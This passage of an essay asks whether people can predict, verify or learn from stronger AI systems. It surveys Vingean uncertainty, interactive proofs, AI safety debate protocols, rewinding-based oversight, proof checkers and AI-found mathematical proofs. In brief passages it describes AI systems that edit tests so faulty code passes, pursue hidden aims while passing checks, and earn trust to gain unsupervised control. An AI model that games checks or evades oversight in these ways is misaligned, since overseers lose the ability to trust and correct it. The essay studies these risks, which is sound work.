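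Kolmogorov complexity is also the wrong measure, because it counts the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. Li's main example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake. A Go board has only 361 points, so nine bits are enough to specify any move. Another of Li's examples is the motion of a trillion molecules. The formula takes their starting positions and speeds as given, and a short program containing the laws of motion could calculate the rest. Both examples are hard because they take so much calculation, yet by Li's measure they are well within the human horizon.

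Li accepts that minds can build very complex ideas out of small steps. The paper's conclusion about AI therefore holds only if a system's strategy is irreducible, meaning that it can't be reached through a series of steps small enough for a human to follow. Li gives no evidence that AlphaGo's move was irreducible. Deutsch could also reply that if nobody can give an account of a strategy that is shorter than the full calculation, the strategy has no explanation, and the machine doesn't understand it either. Explanations that exist but are extremely long are a harder problem for his view.

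### When the dispute is about time and cost

In November 2026 mathematicians received a proof of this kind. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. He released the proof as millions of lines of code in Lean, a language for checking mathematics by computer, and two expert organisations confirmed it. He did not release a version for human readers. The written version is 60,000 pages long and would take more than 16 years to read at ten pages a day.

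A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* worries that understanding could disappear from mathematics if machines supply the proofs, because mathematicians have come to value proofs more than the understanding behind them. Still, the length of this proof isn't evidence that it contains a concept humans can't form. Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary, so someone may well find a much shorter version.

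Deutsch and his critics could agree on all of this. He would say that mathematicians can understand the proof, and they would add that doing so may take years. That delay may be acceptable for a conjecture that had been open for 167 years.

Being able to understand an explanation eventually is less helpful to someone who has to act soon. Suppose an AI system advises the engineer in charge of a dam to lower the reservoir by Friday, which would flood farms downstream. She could follow its reasoning completely after two years of study, but she has to decide this week whether to open the gates. For that decision, reasoning that takes two years to follow is no more useful than reasoning that no human could ever follow. She has to rely on other evidence, such as how often the system has been right before and whether the pressure gauges in the dam show what it predicted.

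## The view that people can predict or check a stronger mind without following it

The engineer at the dam may not need to follow the AI system's reasoning. If she knows what the system is for, she can predict roughly what will happen when she takes its advice, and she can test some of its claims herself. Researchers have worked out in some detail what a weaker mind can predict about a stronger one and what it can check.

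### Predicting the result but not the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, came across the problem of predicting a stronger mind while writing science fiction. He had written a story about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence, and later tried to write a similar one about a human. The editor John Campbell turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference website about AI, quotes Vinge's conclusion that once people create intelligences greater than their own, extrapolation breaks down and the world "will pass beyond our understanding".

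The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital, thinks Vinge was only partly right. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play those moves and do as well as Deep Blue against anyone. So a person who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves.

People can predict some of a stronger mind's choices without being able to predict all of them. A club chess player can often see that a stronger program is about to recapture a queen. But even if she has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each move correctly, her chance of predicting all 40 of the program's moves in a game is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. The moves she misses are probably the ones that make the program better than she is.

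A chess player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat her. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport. He can't predict which way his friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere and had to take a completely different route.

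Chess ratings show how this confidence depends on the capability gap. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player's expected score is 0.5 against an equal opponent, 0.76 against one rated 200 points lower, 0.91 against one rated 400 lower and 0.99 against one rated 800 lower. As the gap widens, the weaker player finds it harder to predict the stronger player's moves, but the result becomes easier to predict.

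Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. Let A be the stronger mind's next action and G the set of outcomes it is aiming for. The observer's uncertainty is Vingean when

- P(A = a) is low even for the observer's best guess, a
- P(the outcome is in G) is high

An observer can't work out how likely a chess program is to beat her from how likely she thinks it is to make each move. Arbital demonstrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, the observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about either program's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought had a 1 per cent chance, she has probably missed something, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably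 a blunder.

Her confidence in Deep Blue depends on knowing that it chooses its moves to win. If a grandmaster has secretly taken a bribe to lose to an amateur, spectators who don't know about the bribe will confidently predict the wrong result, and the grandmaster's skill will only help to hide that the loss is deliberate.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can try to infer it. Arbital suggests looking for a short description that fits all the results of the agent's past actions. Even without knowing the final goal, people might recognise some of the means. If they found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently. But almost any large project needs power, so people would learn little from the cables about what the aliens wanted the power for.

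The observer also needs to know what the stronger mind can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock over the board. A system with internet access has many more options, and people are less likely to have thought of them all.

### What Legg's theorem does and doesn't rule out

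A mathematical result from 2006 seems to limit prediction more severely. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A program learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measures the complexity of both sequences and predictors by their Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them.

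He proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. A predictor that can cope with all sequences up to a high level of complexity must therefore be very complex itself.

The proof starts with any predictor and adds a second program that runs it, reads its prediction for the next digit, and outputs the opposite. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence. The second program is just the predictor with a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on at least one simple sequence.

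Legg also proved that mathematicians can't identify the most powerful predictors. In any consistent formal system, once n is large enough, nobody can prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even when it does. He estimates that this happens when n is around 1,000.

A simple mind may still be able to predict a complex one. The theorem is about predictors that must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, whereas a person dealing with one stronger mind needs to predict only that mind. Legg shows that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros is complex, but a program that always guesses zero makes no mistakes after the first million digits.

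Another of his results weakens the apparent limit further. A single short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit can be written by some program within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. Any machine that works at a practical speed easily meets this condition. The predictor would be hopelessly slow, though, because it tries huge numbers of programs. People can't predict such a machine this way because of the amount of calculation required, not because only complex minds can predict complex ones.

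Like the program that does the opposite of what the predictor expects, a penalty taker who knows which way a goalkeeper will dive can shoot the other way, without being more intelligent than the goalkeeper. But a mind with a goal can't always do the opposite of what is expected. If Deep Blue avoided every move its opponent expected, it would often have to play a worse one.

### Testing a claim by asking questions

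Someone who asks a stronger mind a question usually needs to know whether the answer is right, and sometimes that is easy to check. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking that 89 and 97 are factors takes only one multiplication. Computer scientists use P for the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP for those for which it can quickly check the evidence for a "yes".

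For many true claims, nobody knows of any short evidence to check. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed that a verifier could test such claims by questioning the prover. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier doesn't trust it. The verifier has limited power and follows the procedure honestly. An interactive proof must meet two conditions:

- completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier
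- soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a small probability

The best-known example uses networks, which mathematicians call graphs. A network is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them. Two networks count as the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose one network has six points joined in a ring, and another has six points joined to form two separate triangles. Both have six lines, and every point has two lines, but no renumbering turns one network into the other.

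This is easy to see with six people, but large networks can be very hard to compare. With 30 points there are about 2.7 × 10³² possible renumberings. A prover could show that two networks are the same by revealing the right renumbering. If the prover claims that they differ, the verifier can test the claim like this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. She renumbers its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
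3. The prover says which network she chose.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and she accepts the claim only if every answer is correct.

If the networks really differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one she chose. If they are the same, her renumbered copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

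or about one in a million. Greater intelligence would not improve a cheat's chances, because the renumbered network contains no information about the coin. The verifier ends up almost certain that the networks differ, though she may have no idea how. In the same way, a host who can't tell two wines apart can test a guest who says they taste different, by pouring from one bottle or the other at random.

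In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several colleagues, showed how much a verifier can learn by asking questions. The class IP contains the problems for which a verifier with limited time can check a prover's answer in this way. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. Shamir proved that the two classes are the same:

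IP = PSPACE

A verifier can test the answer to a problem that she might need longer than the age of the universe to solve. The method turns the prover's claim into a series of claims about polynomials, which are formulas such as 2x³ + x − 5. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can be equal at no more than three values of x. If the verifier picks x at random from a million possibilities, a false polynomial passes her test at most three times in a million. Each round leaves a simpler claim to test, until she can do the last calculation herself. Over 100 rounds, a dishonest prover's chance of success is at most 0.03 per cent.

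This method requires writing the whole problem as an exact calculation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. People have to judge whether each passage is correct, and nobody can write that judgement as a polynomial. Computer scientists treat it as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can examine. Shamir's result does not carry over to problems with an arbitrary oracle.

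### Two AI systems before a weaker judge

Adding a second prover avoids this obstacle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying to win. Suppose the judge asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob says Bali is better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but each debater has chosen the strongest reply it could find.

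Counting prime numbers is a more exact example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. Bob objects, so Alice has to say how many there are from 1 to 512 and how many from 513 to 1,024. The true figures are 97 and 75. Hers must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. If Alice says that 561 is prime, the judge can divide it by 3 and find that she is wrong. The judge has done ten additions and one division. To check a count of the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰, a hundred rounds would be enough.

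Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly, even when the judge has limited computing power. Unlike Shamir's result, theirs still holds when the problem involves an oracle such as human judgement.

The judge needs to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of s tiny steps, each combining two yes-or-no values. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, its result and its two inputs, which comes to at most

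log₂ s + 3 bits

A large language model uses a trillion operations to produce one word. If each operation consists of about a thousand tiny steps, a judge could settle a dispute about the whole calculation by reading 53 bits, slightly less than a computer uses to store a seven-letter word. The judge would still not know why the model produced the word it did, and neither would someone who redid the sums by hand.

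Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say this has to be tested for each kind of question and list several ways it could fail. The judge might already believe something false and refuse to give it up. In a debate about advanced mathematics, the judge might have to check an inference full of words they don't know. They might be able to if the argument's form is simple enough, but a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

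### Flaws that nobody can find

In the example of the primes, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had got wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes what happens when neither debater knows where the error is. They ran debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

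They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't say which without finding a factor. If the honest debater guesses, and the two keep dividing the range, they will almost certainly end up at a small range that doesn't contain a factor. The judge will then find that the dishonest debater was right about that range.

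Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work for long. The honest debater could explain that it is much easier to show that a number has factors than to find them, so being unable to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano could see no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics. An honest argument has no wrong steps and a dishonest one has very few, so a judge who checks steps at random is unlikely to tell them apart. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

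The capability gap makes this worse. Experts often reach a conclusion through concepts and experience that they can't break down into steps a layperson could check. An explanation written for laypeople may be so long, and so unlike the expert's own thinking, that even the expert couldn't find a mistake in it. A stronger mind might therefore know the right answer but be unable to defend it to a weaker judge.

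*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by having the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a human can judge. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the full argument may be far too long for an AI system to write, even if the system's own reasoning was short.

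*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the second debater an easier job. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and she gains more the further off he was. Suppose one of her ten claims is false, neither debater knows which, and Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so he is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way on the next level down, he is wrong by about one point, so hiding it gains her almost nothing.

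But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. Even when Alice is right, she can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts don't change the conclusion. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and three of its authors later found and corrected an error in its main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could change the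 result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, he can instead win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

The saving grows when each paper's reliability depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, which makes 970,299 claims at the lowest level. If Alice has a two-thirds majority at every level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of tracing a lie down to a false claim in one debate. Over 300 debates, he has about a 99 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

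In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This guarantee also holds for each individual question, while the 2025 guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query. This strong result leaves out a lot of good reasoning. A murder case may depend on a single alibi, and it would be a mistake to reject the alibi for that reason.

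### Checking without an honest debater

All these forms of debate rely on one debater arguing for the truth. If both AI systems are trying to convince the judge of the same false claim, neither will object to it. Chen and colleagues therefore went back to a single prover, and assumed that the final answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong.

Suppose that share is 1 per cent. To defend a false answer, the prover must then misreport more than 1 per cent of the judgements. A verifier who checks 500 of them at random will miss every false one less than 1 per cent of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007. This is true whether the task involved ten thousand judgements or ten billion. The verifier must also test whether the prover combined the judgements correctly, which is the part an interactive proof can handle.

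*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check an AI model's work while consulting a human judge less often. The verifier saves the model's state and restores it before each question, so the model answers each one without knowing what the others were. This can't be done to a person, though police question witnesses separately for a similar reason. In a small trial with an image classifier in place of the human judge, the verifier typically consulted it 76 times, while redoing the largest task directly would have taken 67 million consultations. The method's guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

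The protocol for comparing networks also avoids cryptography, because its security depends only on a secret coin flip. Many practical proof systems are secure only if the prover can't solve certain hard mathematical problems, which is risky to assume about a stronger mind. Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results, still under review when they wrote, that claim to refute a well-known conjecture about how long some problems take to solve. If those results are correct, there is also a faster attack on the problem behind elliptic-curve encryption.

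People are less reliable than the verifiers in these theorems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Repeating a check helps when a human judge makes random slips, but not when the judge makes the same mistake every time, such as always preferring the more confident speaker.

### What a proof checker guarantees

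Spot checks are of little use on a mathematical proof, because one wrong step among a million can ruin it. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step. The author writes the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether a mathematician wrote it or an AI system found it by trial and error. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. People can guard against bugs by inspecting the kernel, which is fairly short, and by running the proof through independently written checkers. They should also check that the author hasn't assumed anything extra, and Lean can help by listing every axiom that the proof relies on.

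A reader who wants to know only whether a theorem is true can skip the proof. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 60,000 pages, but the hypothesis takes a few lines. The reader needs to understand only those lines and the definitions they use.

Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. Its natural numbers don't go below zero, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. Its main mathematical library also defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0. These conventions are convenient, but someone who doesn't know about them may state a different theorem from the one they meant and end up with a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

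The same mistake is easy to make with machines. Suppose a lift company asks for a proof that its new lift's doors never open between floors. Doors that never open at all would meet this requirement. The company could also require the doors to open at each floor, but it might then forget to require that they not close on a passenger. Somebody has to think of each requirement, because a proof checker can't detect missing ones.

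### Questions without an exact form

The engineer at the dam could ask for a proof that the pressure will stay below a given limit if she opens the gates. The proof would apply to a mathematical model of the dam, and the real dam might have a crack that isn't in the model. She could not ask for a proof that protecting the town is worth flooding the farms, because that depends on how she weighs a small risk to many people against a certain loss to a few.

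Many ordinary tasks also have requirements that nobody writes down. Li and colleagues describe how an AI system doing social science research could calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups of people and report only the most surprising one. Every number in the report might be correct, but a good researcher would know the finding was probably a fluke. They also mention that AI systems learning to program have sometimes edited the tests so that faulty code would pass. This met the stated condition, but the code didn't do what people wanted.

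The safety of an AI system is especially hard to define exactly, because the definition would have to cover every kind of harm in every situation the system might meet. People can ask for proofs of narrower claims, such as that a program never sends data outside a company's network. Debate can handle less exact questions, but its guarantees then depend on the human judge's answers being mostly right.

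### Correct results and unknown aims

Critics reply that a person can check all of a stronger mind's results and still not know its goal. For some purposes this doesn't matter. If a prover falsely claims that two networks differ, the verifier will almost certainly catch the lie, whatever the prover's motives. This is an advantage over Vingean prediction, which can fail badly if the observer is wrong about the goal.

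But a check applies only to the claim someone thought to test. Suppose a thousand plans for the reservoir would all pass the engineer's tests. The AI system could choose the one that best served some other purpose, such as making her more dependent on its advice, and she would find nothing wrong with it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can likewise pursue a hidden aim by choosing among arguments that all lead to the correct verdict.

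A good record doesn't show what a system's goal is. One system's goal might be to keep the dam safe, while another's might be to earn the engineer's trust until she lets it operate the gates by itself. Both would give her good advice this week, so she could predict Friday's result correctly without knowing which system she had, but she would need to know that before letting it operate the gates.

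## Can people learn what a stronger machine knows?

Someone who checks a stronger machine's answers may learn only whether those answers are right. If people could learn what the machine knows, they could apply that knowledge to new problems themselves.

Trying to teach people a stronger machine's concepts also tests the claims about closure. If today's strongest systems rely on concepts that human minds can't form, even the best experts should fail to learn from them. If people can understand anything that can be explained, good teaching should work. A success would be stronger evidence than a failure, because it would prove that people can understand that piece of knowledge, while a failure might only mean that the explanation was bad or the time too short.

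Board games are useful for studying this question because the capability gap between humans and machines is large and easy to measure. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A human rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

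### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that its neural network contains many human chess concepts. The overlap may be only partial, though. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers.

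In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations. It ends up with one line of play that it rates highest and others that it rates lower. For every position in a line, its neural network produces a long list of numbers that represents the position. Call this list zₜ⁺ at step t of the best line and zₜ⁻ at the same step of a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, such that

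v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Many lists of weights would do, so they took the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. The weights define a score that is at least as high throughout AlphaZero's chosen plan as in the plans it rejected. If the score happened to measure how freely White's pieces can move, for example, the concept would be a plan to free the pieces. Other positions in which AlphaZero's best line passes the same test then serve as puzzles for that concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

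Many of the concepts this method finds are already familiar, or apply to only one position. To find those that can be learned from examples, the researchers used a half-trained version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of a concept's puzzles, trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both tests.

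Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, which were moves with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
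| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the sample is tiny. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of at least eight rises in ten changes would have been 5.5 per cent. Schut and colleagues report a much firmer result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits their totals gives at least 0.32. They call the study a proof of concept.

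The study also had no control group of players who took both tests without studying AlphaZero's solutions in between, so the second set of puzzles may simply have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, rather than to apply a particular concept. They had ruled out a similar explanation for the half-trained program by giving it random positions from AlphaZero's games to study, which helped it much less. A similar comparison among human players would make the result far more convincing.

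One of the puzzles shows what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, tempting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the black king's defences by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

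Chess players already know every idea in this plan. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how it combines ideas, and in giving less weight to rules of thumb such as the value of each piece. They admit it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's plans and got better at predicting its moves, but neither they nor the researchers could fully explain the concept in words.

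The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers removed any concept that another program couldn't learn from examples, and their method finds only concepts that a simple list of weights can represent. If AlphaZero has ideas that people can't learn, this search probably missed them.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In 2017, AlphaGo beat the Chinese player Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". Programs of similar strength soon became available to everyone, so Go players have had years to learn from them, whereas the four grandmasters had only a short time.

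*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then began to improve after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and similar programs were released the following year.

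Shin and colleagues found that memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this improvement. Moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, also got better. So did moves 21 to 50, even though the sequence of play was new in 99 per cent of games by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, which would have taken them beyond what they had memorised.

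*Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes other research which found that the quality of play rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program's release, and levelled off at a gain of about two points in under two years. Younger players gained the most. Korean professionals who were in the army, and so had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. These soldiers are roughly the control group that the chess study lacked, although they may also have had less time to practise.

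Over a longer period, the change looks smaller. Beheim compared the first two moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites this as a warning against inferring lasting change from a burst of novelty. But two moves are a small part of a game, and Shin and colleagues looked at the first 60. Beheim's measure also compares each period with the one before, so it falls once players settle into new habits, even if they haven't returned to the old ones. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement between human moves and those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program has risen steeply since 2017.

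Go players seem to have learned a style of play without gaining all the ability it requires. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. When this "tension" is high, a single move can affect several fights. Since 2016 professionals have kept tension higher, closer to the level in games between superhuman programs. But the rise began around 2008, when weaker programs were already improving, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. In evenly balanced games, humans still make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the strongest programs seem to make few errors throughout.

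A professional can therefore understand why it is good to leave five fights unresolved, but still lose track of them. This limit on how much people can hold in mind, like the one Halford found with graphs, may be why the improvement levelled off so soon, even if humans can form every concept involved.

### Proofs that people can explain

In mathematics, a machine's discovery usually comes as a proof. Specialists may only be able to confirm that the proof is correct, or they may also be able to explain why the theorem is true. Several AI proofs from 2026 already have such explanations.

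In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes how nine mathematicians checked the argument and translated it into ordinary mathematical language. They published on the day OpenAI announced the result, so they must have received the proof earlier, but we can't tell from the dates how long they needed. The proof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field, and the nine had to discuss, simplify and improve it before others could build on it.

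The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones at certain tasks. An AI system proved it in early November. Within weeks, the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and human experts had gone through and understood it, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* by Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after.

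Two other results probably belong with these. In October OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and outside researchers have since proved that it works. Writing such a proof normally requires understanding why the method works, although an AI system can now do much of the labour. That month OpenAI also released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but complained that it gave too little credit to the earlier human work it rests on, so they evidently understood it well enough to see where its ideas came from.

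In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, who says the proof uses many things "that people had toyed with". He thinks they may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. Like AlphaZero's bishop move, the proof combined familiar parts in a new way.

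### Proofs that people can only certify

By contrast, no one can yet explain the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, although proof checkers have confirmed its Lean code. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released it, chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge was not yet an expert in those steps and that he warned his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

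In interviews recorded before this proof existed, Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, said that people might fail to understand such a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime (Head Topics, *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*). Bad explanation is part of the problem here. Alpöge says the code "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up, and he has promised to write the argument out properly. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, suggests that researchers could divide a proof like this and study it piece by piece.

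Experience with computer code is somewhat encouraging, because a Lean proof is a kind of program and programmers often have to work out what someone else's code does. Letovsky, who recorded programmers thinking aloud as they did this in the 1980s, hopes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that some of what researchers know about understanding software will carry over to mathematics.

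But a proof can also go decades without being simplified. The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked a huge number of cases. They understand why checking those cases is enough, but as Terence Tao points out in the same set of interviews, they still have no conceptually clear proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was only two weeks old in early December, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months looking for insights in it.

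If a second proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, people could learn from it why the hypothesis is true before they understand Claude's proof. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released the incomplete 900-page proof on the day Alpöge announced his result, after almost 12 years of work without AI. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, says that it takes a completely different approach and seems credible, without major gaps.

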